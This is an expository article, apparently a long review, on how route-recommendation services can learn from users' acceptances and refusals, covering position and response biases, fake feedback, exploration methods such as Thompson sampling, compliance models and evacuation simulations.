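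If the service always lists the route with the best prediction first, the effects of quality and position can't be separated in its logs. The service therefore has to randomize the order on some requests. Suppose users choose A 95% of the time when A comes first, and choose B 94% of the time when B comes first, leaving 6% for A. A's average share over both orders is (0.95 + 0.06) / 2, or 50.5%, so almost all of its apparent advantage came from being listed first. Once the order is random, the service can store the probability of each order along with the propensity of each route and use both to compute the weights.

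The same kind of test can measure the effect of the highlight. If the app turns it off on randomly chosen trips, B's acceptance rate falls from 0.64 to 0.55. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by the 45% of users who dislike B gives the false-acceptance rate of 0.2 used in the reward correction. This avoids asking users for their opinion, but measuring a difference this small precisely takes many trips.

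Acceptance is even weaker evidence that drivers like a route when their employer penalises them for leaving it. If 90% of the drivers who dislike a route follow it to avoid a penalty, A's recorded rate is 0.96 and B's is 0.955. Detecting this difference would take about 25,500 responses per route, 17 times as many as when drivers choose freely. If a few dispatchers enforce the rule more strictly on B, its recorded rate can easily exceed A's.

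This calculation is only an illustration, since Samson and Sumi did not recruit professional drivers. A service should at least record whether the driver was free to refuse and keep coerced acceptances out of the preference data. To learn what drivers who aren't free to refuse think of the routes, an employer could suspend the penalty for rejecting a route on randomly selected trips, or let drivers rate routes anonymously.

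### Biases that require a different question

Users who rate a trip are rarely typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, cautions that users choose whether to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so the conversations they rate may differ from the rest. About three quarters of those ratings were positive in late 2024, but that doesn't mean three quarters of all users were satisfied.

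Suppose 55% of users like route B, but only 10% of those who like it rate it, compared with 30% of those who dislike it. Out of 1,000 trips, the service gets 55 positive and 135 negative ratings, so B's approval appears to be 29%. If the chance of responding depended only on things in the log, such as trip length, the service could weight the ratings as it does with propensities. It cannot do this when the chance depends on the opinion itself, because the log does not contain the opinions of users who didn't respond. The service can fix this by asking a random sample of travellers and persuading most of them to answer.

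The design of the feedback control also affects which problems users report. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers, but some didn't use them for serious or technical problems because they assumed the buttons were only for voting. A navigation app could therefore receive fewer thumbs-down ratings for a dangerous junction than for a slightly slow road, unless it has a clearly separate way to report hazards.

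Politeness is another source of false approval. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small language models that worked as shopping assistants for simulated users. A separate model judged from users' reactions which attempts had succeeded, and each night the system retrained the assistants on those attempts. When the judge counted polite thanks as approval, the performance of three of the five assistants collapsed after the first night. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of the five assistants close to the performance possible with known outcomes, but it accepted so few examples that their performance then declined.

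Across 97 two-week runs, final performance tended to be worse when a larger share of the training examples were failures (correlation −0.81). In a separate customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the assistant. Similarly, a driver who arrives happily on route B cannot know how long route C would have taken.

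Asking users to compare two routes can avoid some of these difficulties. Campigotto and colleagues chose this kind of question because people can usually say which of two routes they prefer, but not by how much. Their formula also allows for inconsistent answers, because it treats the higher-scoring route as more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. The service can show both routes with equal prominence and ask when the user is not in a hurry.

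However, people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they do on the road. Samson and Sumi describe a web survey in which people said they considered speed most. In the same survey, when they chose a route home from work on a prototype screen, 49.1% chose the most fuel-efficient route and only 18.4% the fastest. On the road, the drivers in Samson and Sumi's own study mostly considered familiarity.

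### False signals from residents and organised groups

Some people have a reason to mislead the service. Residents may want fewer cars on their street, and shop owners may want more to pass. Waze lets users report accidents and closures, so they can divert traffic with a false report. They can also divert it with false acceptances and rejections, which affect the policy for longer because it learns from them.

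A small number of false responses can reverse the ranking of two routes with similar acceptance rates. If A and B each have 1,000 genuine responses, 126 false acceptances of B or 91 false rejections of A are enough to lift B's rate above A's. On a less common journey with 50 genuine responses per route, seven false acceptances of B are enough.

Estimating each user's reliability helps when some users are usually wrong. Erskine and colleagues compared a learner that assumed its simulated trainer was right 80% of the time with one that estimated the figure. When the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%, the first learner performed poorly and the second performed well. Advise counts approval from a trainer who is usually wrong as evidence against an action, so even persistently false feedback becomes useful once the system recognises it.

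A resident who lies about one street and responds honestly everywhere else will still have a high reliability score. Wang, Liu and Li cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that any learner can be misled if it can assume nothing about how the rewards were corrupted. The service therefore needs evidence that such residents do not control. It can check a reported closure against the cars still driving through, and count an acceptance only if a plausible position trace supports it. It can also limit how many responses from each account affect any one route.

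None of these checks can show whether someone really dislikes a road. To find out, the service can compare the open responses with those from a random sample of users it selects. A group can flood an open feedback button but cannot choose who is in the sample. If B is popular in the open responses but unpopular in the sample, the service should investigate before using the open responses to update the policy. Residents with a genuine complaint about through traffic should also be able to raise it with the road authority, which can close the street to that traffic and so remove the street from the list of candidates.

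## Keeping responses informative as the recommender improves

Even honest, correctly recorded responses can stop being informative. A commuter who has found the app reliable for months may take whatever route it shows, so the app receives an acceptance whether its estimate of the roads is exactly right or slightly wrong. This happens more often as the advice improves.

Most of the evidence on this problem is economic theory and simulation. Evidence about people's willingness to keep giving feedback comes mainly from an online chat community and a study of video feeds.

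### Local drivers and a well-informed app

In *Deviation-Based Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2021) consider an app that has better congestion data than any driver, but less information about the roads themselves than local drivers have. Their example is a hazardous road that is usually empty because locals avoid it. An app that uses only traffic data will recommend this road to strangers. If the app detects that local drivers refuse the road, it can infer that something is wrong before anyone has an accident.

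In the model, each driver chooses between two routes. The value of the first route compared with the second is

xθ + z.

- θ is the fixed character of the roads. All drivers know it, but at first the app knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.
- x describes the trip and determines how much the roads' character matters for it. The driver and the app both know x.
- z is the effect of current congestion, which only the app knows.

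Both x and z vary from trip to trip, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The app sends a message, and the driver takes the route with the higher expected value. The app observes this choice but not how good the trip was.

The app tracks the interval in which θ must lie and uses the midpoint, m, as its estimate. It recommends the first route if xm + z is positive and the second if it is negative, a rule Komiyama and Noda call the straightforward policy. Drivers know this rule, so they can also infer something about congestion from the recommendation.

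Suppose the app has narrowed θ down to between 0 and 0.4, so m is 0.2, and a driver's trip has x = 1. The app recommends the second route only if z is below −0.2. In those cases z averages −0.93, so the driver would reject the recommendation only if θ were above 0.93. When the app recommends the first route, z averages 0.68, so the driver would reject it only if θ were below −0.68. The app has already ruled out both ranges, so the driver accepts either recommendation and the app learns nothing about θ.

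A response can narrow the interval only on trips where the roads' character matters much more than usual. In this example, x must be above 3.06 or below −3.06, which happens on about one trip in 450. Once the interval has shrunk to between 0.1 and 0.3, x must be above about 5.2 or below about −5.2, which happens on about one trip in 4.5 million. Komiyama and Noda prove that when the interval's width w is small, the chance of learning anything from a trip is at most exp(−c/w), where c is a constant.

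The remaining error is small but permanent. An error of size e makes the app recommend the wrong route with probability proportional to e, and each wrong recommendation causes a loss proportional to e, so the average loss per trip is proportional to e². Over T trips, learning tends to stall when the width is around 1/log T. Each later trip then loses around 1/(log T)², so the total regret grows almost in proportion to T.

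### Telling drivers that two routes are about equal

Komiyama and Noda's remedy is a third message. The app names a route only if its estimate, xm + z, differs from zero by more than a margin ε. Otherwise it tells the driver that the two routes are about equal.

A driver who gets this message can work out that z is close to −xm, which is −0.2 in the example. The driver therefore takes the first route if θ is above 0.2 and the second if it is below. Either choice cuts the app's interval roughly in half.

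The margin is proportional to the interval's width, w, so the app sends the third message less often as it learns. This keeps the total regret below a fixed limit, however many drivers use the app. The chance of sending the message is proportional to w, so it takes about 1/w trips to shrink the interval to five sixths of its width or less. Each trip adds regret proportional to w², so this stage adds about w² × 1/w = w. The limit on each stage's regret is therefore 5/6 of the limit on the one before. Since 1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + … = 6, the total regret is at most six times the limit for the first stage.

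Komiyama and Noda simulated 10,000 drivers 5,000 times, with ε set to a quarter of w.

| Policy | Rule | Average total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Always name the route that seems better | 11.82 |
| Myopic | Choose the two-message rule that is best for the current driver | 12.37 |
| Explore first | Learn as fast as possible, then switch to the straightforward policy | 3.23 |
| Three messages | Name a route, or tell the driver that the two are about equal | 0.127 |

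The third message reduced the loss by 99% compared with the straightforward policy. When the interval was 0.75 wide, it narrowed by an average of 7.6% per trip with three messages and 0.4% with the straightforward policy. At a width of 0.3, the straightforward policy learned nothing in 10,000 trials.

The explore-first policy learned fastest, narrowing the interval by about 25% per trip, but it also experimented on drivers for whom one route was clearly better. With three messages, the app asks for the driver's judgement only when a wrong choice would cause little loss. At the same level of knowledge, the three-message policy's loss per trip was between half and two thirds of the myopic policy's, so even the early drivers were better off.

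On a morning when routes A and B look similar, the app would tell the driver so and record which one they take. This lowers the share of trips on which the app recommends a route and the driver follows it. Komiyama and Noda therefore advise against measuring performance by how often people follow recommendations.

### How realistic the drivers are

The simulated drivers were as idealised as those in the theory. They knew the roads, made no mistakes, and all agreed about what the roads were like. Many of Samson and Sumi's drivers preferred familiar routes to faster ones, and a commuter who is told that A and B are about equal may likewise take A out of habit.

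In the model, one such choice could do lasting damage, because the app permanently rules out every value of θ that does not fit that choice. A real service would have to treat each choice as uncertain evidence, so it would need more responses, and the proof of constant regret would no longer apply. The service would also need separate estimates for groups of users with different road preferences.

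The app must also identify which drivers are experts. Komiyama and Noda expect it to identify local residents who drive often, but someone who knows an area may not know a particular route. In their evacuation model, Guo and colleagues had no data on how familiar each route was, so they assumed a familiarity score of 0.95 for the default.

Drivers also need to understand the message rule. If they read "about equal" as a polite way to recommend the first route listed, their choices will mislead the app. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, relax a related assumption, that the sender knows what the receiver believes. Their algorithms learn a receiver's beliefs through repeated interaction, even if the receiver tries to manipulate the process, and the average loss over T interactions shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)²/T. This is encouraging for regular users, but many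 people use a service only a few times.

Two other assumptions probably make the problem look worse than it is. The model assumes that x is normally distributed, and if extreme values are more common than that, the exponential stall may not occur. The model also limits the app to two or three messages, but many navigation apps show a predicted time for each route. If the app disclosed z exactly, drivers would always choose correctly and regret would be zero from the first trip. A commuter who takes A when the screen shows that B is four minutes faster reveals a good deal about both roads. Blind following is therefore a greater risk when the app automatically starts guidance on one route than when it displays a fair comparison.

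### Exploration and its limits

Telling drivers that two routes are about equal makes their choices more informative, but it does not help with routes the policy rarely shows, which require exploration. The simplest exploration method, epsilon-greedy, shows the best-rated route most of the time and a random one on a fixed share of trips.

If the service knows that A is best but still picks at random on 5% of trips, it loses about 5.8 acceptances per 1,000 trips. Five of those losses come from recommending C, even after hundreds of rejections have shown that C is unpopular. At a constant rate of exploration this loss never stops, so regret grows in proportion to the number of trips. The service can do better by exploring less over time. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, explains that if the exploration schedule ignores users' responses, the best achievable worst-case regret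 over T trips is about T^(2/3), compared with about T^(1/2) for methods that adapt to them. For a million trips, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Thompson sampling is an adaptive method proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the version for yes-or-no responses. The service starts with a count of one acceptance and one rejection for each route, then adds the real responses. The two counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible acceptance rate is. For every request, the service draws one rate at random from each route's curve and shows the route with the highest draw.

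Suppose users have accepted A three times and rejected it once, and have accepted B once and rejected it once. The counts are 4 and 2 for A, and 2 and 2 for B, so the average estimates are 0.67 for A and 0.50 for B. On the next request, the service happens to draw 0.58 for A and 0.71 for B, so it shows B.

B would win the draw 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. This is also the probability that B is the better route, given the responses so far, and the propensity to log. B's share rises to 40% if the commuter accepts it and falls to 17% if the commuter rejects it. After 1,000 responses to each route at their true rates, the service would show B only about 1% of the time.

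Thompson sampling also directs trials to routes that have little data but might still be the best. In an example by Russo and colleagues, one option has 600 successes and 400 failures, a second has 400 and 600, and a third has 4 and 6. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second practically never. Random exploration would test the second and third equally often.

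Another adaptive method favors uncertain routes by ranking each route on the highest value it could plausibly have. Bai, Li and Xiong (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit for Stochastic Shortest Path in Mixed Autonomy*, added this rule to a route planner for self-driving cars and simulated it on a local road network in Shanghai. The modified planner found the best strategy in highly unpredictable traffic, where the standard planner did not.

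In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) used Thompson sampling on a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot chose among six ways of speaking, such as fast and concise or slow and detailed. The team tested three definitions of success: a high rating from the visitor, a proper goodbye, and at least two exchanges. For each definition, the robot first tried every style five times, then learned from 450 more encounters.

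The three definitions led to different preferred styles. The deployment shows that the method can run with walk-up users, but not that it beats choosing at random. The random condition ran mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays, so Song and colleagues judged a fair comparison difficult.

None of these methods makes a blind acceptance informative. If drivers follow every recommendation, exploration only adds acceptances for more routes, and Thompson sampling assigns all of them a high probability of being good. Offering two routes, as in the paired-suggestion algorithm of Yang and colleagues, makes drivers choose between them. This complements the "about equal" message, because the service can use exploration to decide which two routes to display. The service still has to randomise their order, or drivers' choices will mostly reflect which route came first.

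### Who bears the cost of exploration

Drivers left to themselves explore too little. Suppose they expect one road to take 30 minutes and another 32, and each road's true time is fixed but unknown. The first driver chooses the road expected to take 30 minutes, needs 31 and reports it. Later drivers take it too, because 31 is still less than 32, and nobody discovers that the other road takes 20 minutes. Slivkins uses an abstract version of this example to show how an option can stay untried forever. *Recommending Paths* (2018) finds that in a similar road model, the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large compared with an ideal platform that sometimes sends drivers on routes that are worse for them.

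Drivers may still have reason to follow such a platform, because its advice is based on what earlier drivers discovered. According to Slivkins, this works only if the platform withholds some of its information. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016), which uses Waze as an example, also concludes that fully informed users would never explore. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020) adds that full information would draw other drivers onto a newly discovered good road, and the congestion would take away the reward for trying it.

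Komiyama and Noda recommend more openness because their app observes only drivers' choices, so it learns when drivers use their own judgement. The service in Slivkins's model also observes how each trip turned out, so it learns whenever someone follows its advice. A real recommender observes both outcomes and choices. It can measure the travel time on B even if the driver follows its advice blindly, but it can find out whether drivers like B only if their choice is free and informed.

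Exploration can also burden some groups more than others. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) constructed an example based on driving directions for two populations. When a standard algorithm served only the minority, their total regret stayed constant. When it also served the majority, the minority's regret grew with the square root of the number of users. In a slightly different version, the majority's presence helped the minority instead. They proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes.

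Exploration is not always necessary. Raghavan and colleagues also show that if the options' features vary enough from one request to the next, always choosing the option that looks best performs almost as well as any other method, and the harm to minorities nearly disappears. The varied trips across a large city may come close to this condition, but the trips of a commuter who sees the same three routes every morning do not.

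*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) treats dividing the burden of exploration as a negotiation between groups. It uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. If one plan gives two groups gains of 10 each and another gives them 18 and 4, the first is chosen because its product is 100 rather than 72, although the second has the larger total. The service has to choose how to define the groups, for example by neighbourhood or type of driver.

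A service could instead explore only with volunteers. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested a switch that lets users turn exploration on. When the history contained 50 interactions, language models acting as evaluators preferred exploratory lists of five recommendations 72.7% of the time. When it contained only 10, they slightly preferred lists without exploration. Their preferences are weak evidence of what drivers would prefer. People who volunteer to try new routes may also have unusual tastes.

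In any case, exploration on the road needs firm limits. The following are design judgements that none of these studies tested.

- Only routes that have passed the safety filter are eligible. If little is known about a road, the service should first suggest it to local drivers, who can recognise a hazard and refuse.
- An experimental route should take at most a few minutes longer than the one the user would otherwise have received. The service should calculate this with a cautious estimate of the travel time, because predictions for rarely used roads are the least reliable.
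- Each person should get only a few experiments. At a 5% rate, a commuter who makes 40 trips a month would get two.
- Trips to hospitals and other urgent journeys should be exempt.

The service will have no user responses for the routes these limits exclude, which leaves gaps in what it can learn. This is acceptable because the service should not recommend those routes anyway.

### How feedback changes over months

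Explicit feedback, such as ratings, can become scarce as a system improves. The longest record comes from Cobot, a program that joined the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how the program learned when to start conversations, introduce people, comment on the mood, or stay silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker signals.

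Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users responded to 3,171 of them, or 5%. Feedback came from 254 people, but 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. The most active user, whom the researchers call M, gave it 594 times. The researchers had expected a few people to dominate the feedback, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. It received too little feedback from most users to learn any clear preference.

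Cobot learned the preferences of its most dedicated trainers. One of them, M, liked "roll calls", a local word game in which people declare that they share a feeling, and the policy for M chose them 99% of the time. Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. M and another committed trainer gave less feedback of both kinds even as Cobot's behaviour came to match their wishes.

Isbell and colleagues suggest two reasons: satisfied users saw no need to keep praising correct behaviour or punishing an occasional mistake, and users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off. The records of the two trainers support the first reason well, while the second rests mainly on the researchers' experience in the community. In the COACH experiments, people judged an action against what the learner usually did, which may be a third reason.

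A route recommender's average rating could therefore fall while its advice improves. If the service records silence as a rating of zero, the policy may start to abandon routes that users have become used to and so stopped praising. Acceptances will continue, since everyone who travels has to choose a route, but they may become less and less informative.

When users' tastes change, the recommender needs to give old responses less weight. Song and colleagues describe an optional version of Thompson sampling that does this by multiplying the old counts by a factor slightly below 1 at each update. With a factor of 0.99, a response loses half its weight after 69 updates. They did not use this option in the mall. Reducing the weight of old responses also makes the policy less certain, so it resumes exploring and again shows users some routes they may like less.

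Prompts can keep users giving feedback, at least for a while. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that lets people describe what they want to see on YouTube Shorts. In a 10-day field study with 15 participants, one group got brief prompts while browsing, for example when the system was unsure whether a video matched a stated preference. The other group had to open the settings on their own initiative.

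People who got prompts refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Participants in that group tended to forget the tool existed. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feeds and 20.3% of the other group's. This gap also reflects adjustments that were automatic for the prompted group but that the other group had to start by hand. Both groups found the system about equally easy to use, with scores of 84.1 and 83.2 out of 100.

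Ten days is too short to tell whether people would tire of the prompts. People also can't safely answer them while driving. A navigation app could wait until the car is parked and ask only when the answer might change a future recommendation. For the commuter, that could mean one question about A and B after a morning when the two looked equal, and none after a routine trip on A.

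## How travellers and traffic change in response

So far, the commuter's three routes have had fixed approval rates. On a real road network the rates would change, because advice that many people follow affects traffic, which roads people know, and how much they trust the app. Each new batch of responses therefore comes from conditions that the previous policy helped create. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a general result that when predictions influence what they predict, a system that keeps retraining on its latest data may never reach the outcome that is best for its users.

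Most of the evidence on these effects comes from simulations, in which researchers write the rules for how travellers behave. A route-choice study and press reports on food-delivery riders in China add some evidence about real people.

### Advice that helps each driver and slows everyone

Drivers can each make a sensible choice and all end up worse off. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example known as Braess's paradox. Six drivers share a start and a destination. Three take a northern route and three a southern one. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per car. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. With three cars on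 each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

A new link then opens from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. It takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every car on it.

1. The app suggests the link to a northern driver. It cuts the trip from 83 minutes to 81, so the driver accepts. The southern narrow stretch now carries four cars, and the three southern drivers need 93 minutes.
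2. The app suggests the link to one of those southern drivers. It cuts the trip from 93 minutes to 92, so this driver accepts too. The northern narrow stretch now also carries four cars.
3. All six trips take 92 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching alone.

Each time, the link was faster for the driver who accepted the suggestion, so each suggestion would earn +0.75 under Cursor's simplified reward. A penalty for extra minutes would not help. The first driver saved 2 minutes, but the total travel time of all six drivers rose by 26 minutes, so the reward has to include the delay that each driver causes for the others.

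Wang and colleagues use a reward of this kind, which penalises each recommendation by the traveller's own travel time plus the delay it adds for everyone else on the same roads. After about 240 rounds of training, their program sent three drivers along each of the two routes and left the link empty, which brought every trip back to 83 minutes. On a larger test network with 1,700 travellers, it came within 0.35% of the lowest possible total travel time, compared with about 4% when travellers choose for themselves.

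These results assume that every traveller follows the app's recommendation. But a driver the app sends along the northern route could save 2 minutes by taking the link, so they have good reason to refuse. A policy trained only on acceptances would learn to recommend the link, but protecting the whole network requires giving some travellers advice they may not want.

### A formula for compliance

A planner who wants to spread traffic over several roads needs to predict how many people will follow the advice. In the evacuation model of Guo and colleagues, each traveller either follows the recommended route or takes the default route to the same destination. The probability of following is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where

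x = −0.20 − 2.00 × extra time + 1.10 × familiarity + 1.00 × past performance − 0.70 × congestion.

- Extra time is how much longer the recommended route should take than the default, in units of 15 minutes.
- Familiarity is how well the group of travellers knows the route, from 0 to 1.
- Past performance is a running score for the quality of earlier advice, from 0 to 1.
- Congestion is the traffic already due to enter the roads on the route, relative to their capacity.

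Suppose the extra time is 0.2 (three minutes), familiarity and congestion are both 0.5, and past performance is 0.6. Then x is −0.20 − 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.20, and 55% of travellers follow the advice. If past performance falls to 0.2, x falls to −0.20 and compliance to 45%. In this example, bad advice in the past reduces compliance as much as three more minutes of travel time would.

The planner updates the performance score every 15 minutes. The new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the share of recommendations that succeeded. A recommendation succeeds if the route was at most 5% slower than the default, and recommendations of the default itself do not count. If every recommendation fails, the score drops from 0.6 to 0.2 in five periods, or 75 minutes. Recovery takes between three and four periods if every recommendation succeeds.

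When the planner advises 1,000 people to take a bypass, the fall in compliance means that 450 take it instead of 550. The other 100 join the road the advice was meant to relieve. To get 550 people onto the bypass at the lower rate, the planner would have to advise about 1,220.

Advice can also undermine itself. If nearly everyone follows a recommendation to take the bypass, the bypass may become slower than the road they left. The score then falls, and fewer people follow the next recommendation. As travellers return to the default road, it slows down and the bypass begins to look good again.

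The score is only a proxy for trust. It compares travel times on the two roads and doesn't measure what travellers think. Everyone in a group has the same score, even if one traveller has had good advice all morning and another has spent an hour in a queue.

### Learning from acceptances without rewarding them

The planner does not know the five coefficients in the formula. It starts with 3,000 equally weighted guesses. After each period, it multiplies each guess's weight by the probability that guess gave to the observed responses, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

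Suppose there are two equally weighted guesses, 55% compliance and 45% compliance, and 56 of 100 travellers follow the advice. The ratio of the first guess's weight to the second's grows by a factor of (0.55/0.45)^(56 − 44), or about 11, so the first guess's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.92. Only informative recommendations count, as in the earlier discussion of default routes. The planner keeps receiving them because it always gives every route at least a small share of travellers.

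The planner's reward is the negative sum of travel times across the network and penalties for people who have not reached safety. The planner uses acceptances only to predict where people will go. Raising the acceptance rate by recommending everyone's default route does not in itself increase the reward, and advice that most people refuse can still earn a high reward if enough people follow it to relieve a bottleneck.

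Guo and colleagues trained each version of the policy in advance with proximal policy optimization, on 64,000 simulated evacuations, and the policy also stays fixed during the evacuation. It receives new inputs every 15 minutes, including the current estimates of the coefficients, the performance scores and the probability of an incident. The advice can therefore change in response to travellers within minutes, whereas Cursor has to retrain its model to achieve the same effect.

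With this design, a few noisy responses cannot damage the policy, but the simulated travellers must resemble real ones. If drivers refuse a route because of a toll and the formula has no term for tolls, the planner will attribute their refusals to something else.

### The Massachusetts tests

The main test simulates a three-hour evacuation on highways in Eastern Massachusetts. Four groups of 1,053 travellers are waiting at the start, and more arrive later. All four default routes cross the same stretch of road, where an incident can multiply travel time by 3.5 and cut capacity to a fifth. Each group also has a bypass that takes less than 1% longer on empty roads, and a slower third route. The test ends with a penalty of 5 hours for every traveller still on the road and 20 hours for everyone who has not yet left.

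Guo and colleagues compared their planner with nine others in 1,000 simulated evacuations. The table shows six of the ten.

| Planner | Mean cost (hours) |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead and learns the coefficients | 3,317.5 |
| Considers current departures only, knows the true coefficients | 3,504.5 |
| Considers current departures only, learns the coefficients | 3,529.0 |
| Favours routes with shorter predicted times | 6,901.8 |
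| Splits travellers equally among the routes | 7,980.7 |
| Recommends only default routes | 27,019.5 |

Planning ahead cut travel time by 5.3% compared with the short-sighted planner that was given the true coefficients. Having those coefficients saved the short-sighted planner only 24.5 hours, so in this test planning ahead helped much more than better information about travellers. The forward-looking planner sent 74% of travellers to the bypass, 17% to the third route and 9% to the default. The short-sighted one stopped using the default and sent 40% to the slow third route.

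A smaller test helps explain why foresight matters. It had 30 travellers who all followed the recommended routes, so the researchers could calculate the best plan exactly. A planner that minimised only the current period's cost ended up with 3.7 times the minimum cost, because it sent everyone along the shorter routes and they reached a shared bottleneck two periods later. The forward-looking method found the best plan in four of five training runs.

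About 70% of the 5.3% gain came from having fewer travellers still on the road when time ran out. Without the penalty for unfinished trips, the planner still saved 55 hours of travel, or 2.7%. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on how heavily the designers penalise an unfinished trip, and failing to finish a trip matters more in an evacuation than on the way to work.

Another set of tests compared planners that updated their beliefs during the operation with planners that kept their initial ones, using a policy trained separately for each. Updating lowered the cost by 2.8% when the initial beliefs about travellers were accurate, 3.0% when biased and 3.3% when vague. Planners with perfect information did only 1 to 13 hours better than those that updated their beliefs.

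These figures combine the value of learning from acceptances with the value of learning about the incident and about how well the advice performed, because the planners without updates ignored all three. Incident information was unusually good in this test, because travel times at the end of each period showed exactly whether the road had been blocked. Without the penalty for unfinished trips, the gain from all the updates together shrank to between 6 and 11 hours, and two of the three confidence intervals included zero.

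The simulated travellers also followed the compliance formula exactly, so the planner only had to estimate five numbers. The road layout favoured guidance too, because all the travellers habitually drove through the same bottleneck, which had a bypass of almost equal length. There is less to gain from guidance in a city where drivers already use many different roads.

### Training with and without refusal

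Earlier route-guidance systems often learned in simulations where every driver obeyed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning to Maximize Arterial Usage during Extreme Congestion* (2023) tested a trained program that diverts cars from a congested motorway onto city streets, but made 20% or 40% of the cars told to divert stay on the motorway. These refusals lowered average speeds, although the loss levelled off.

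Researchers have since accounted for refusals in training. Guo and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Yun and colleagues that allows for travellers who deviate from advice meant to benefit the whole network. Guo's group says such work has generally fixed the rules for travellers' responses in advance, while its own planner learns them as it goes.

*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) also aims to guide travellers along the routes that are best for the whole network. It notes that most theoretical approaches assume perfect compliance, although drivers tend to deviate from recommendations. Its method therefore learns how far drivers comply.

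Training that allows for imperfect compliance has also improved advice given repeatedly during a drive. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Advisories Under Driving Compliance Errors* reports average speeds up to 2.2 times as high when training includes drivers' errors in following instructions. *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that estimates how closely a driver follows its advice and adjusts to it. In a driving simulator, this system made travel more efficient than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

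Errors can accumulate when each instruction assumes the driver followed the last one. However, a commuter who refuses a route before leaving home makes only one choice, and usually takes a reasonable alternative. This suggests that a turn-by-turn recommender has more reason to model refusal than one that offers whole routes. A service can check this in its own simulator by training one policy with refusals and one without, then testing both on travellers who sometimes refuse.

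### Trust and familiarity over longer periods

*Evaluating the effects of information reliability on travellers' route choice* supports the idea that people follow reliable advice more often. It reports compliance of 85% when information was highly reliable, 67% when reliability was intermediate and 64% when it was low. Most of the drop occurred between high and intermediate reliability. In Guo and colleagues' formula, by contrast, equal drops in past performance have nearly equal effects on compliance when it is around 50%. Three levels are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, but a planner that relies on the formula could underestimate how much compliance will fall after a moderate decline in quality.

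Trust can also change how people use information, even when they don't refuse it outright. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) simulates drivers who choose a route each day according to the cost they expect, which they estimate from their memory, their own latest trip and the guidance. When the guidance turns out to be wrong, they trust it less and give it less weight the next day.

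In a simplified example that leaves out memory, a driver's last trip on a route took 30 minutes, and the app now predicts 20. If the driver gives the app's prediction a weight of 0.6, the expected time is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 minutes. If bad predictions have reduced the weight to 0.2, the expected time is 28 minutes, and the driver will choose a rival route that takes 26 minutes, which they would have rejected at the higher weight. The driver's taste in roads has not changed, and the app's prediction may be correct this time.

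The model includes a period in which an attacker manipulates the guidance. Losing trust protects drivers during the attack because they rely more on their own experience. Afterwards it harms them, since they also discount guidance that is accurate again. A service that retrains while this distrust lasts would record many rejections of good routes, so it should mark the period in its log and keep those responses out of the preference data.

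Familiarity also changes as people follow advice. Guo and colleagues keep it fixed, which is reasonable for a three-hour evacuation but not for a daily commute. In the worked example with 55% compliance, raising familiarity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases compliance to 65% even though the route is no faster. A commuter who has taken B every day for a year may accept it partly because the app kept recommending it. B may have become the default, in which case accepting it is weak evidence of the commuter's judgement.

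The service can look for this effect by comparing established users with newcomers who make the same trip. If only people who have long been recommended B accept it readily, habit may explain much of its lead.

### Users and recommenders that adapt to each other

Some users deliberately limit how much a recommender influences them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this for online content. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1. After a user clicks on a recommendation, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their most recent opinion and the position of the recommended item. If they don't click, the item is left out of the average, and their opinion moves back towards the original.

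Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the original opinion, 0.2 for the latest and 0.5 for the recommendation. A user who starts at −1 and clicks on every item at +1 ends up at 0.25, on the other side of the issue. If the user then stops clicking, the opinion moves to −0.5 after one step and −0.8 after two.

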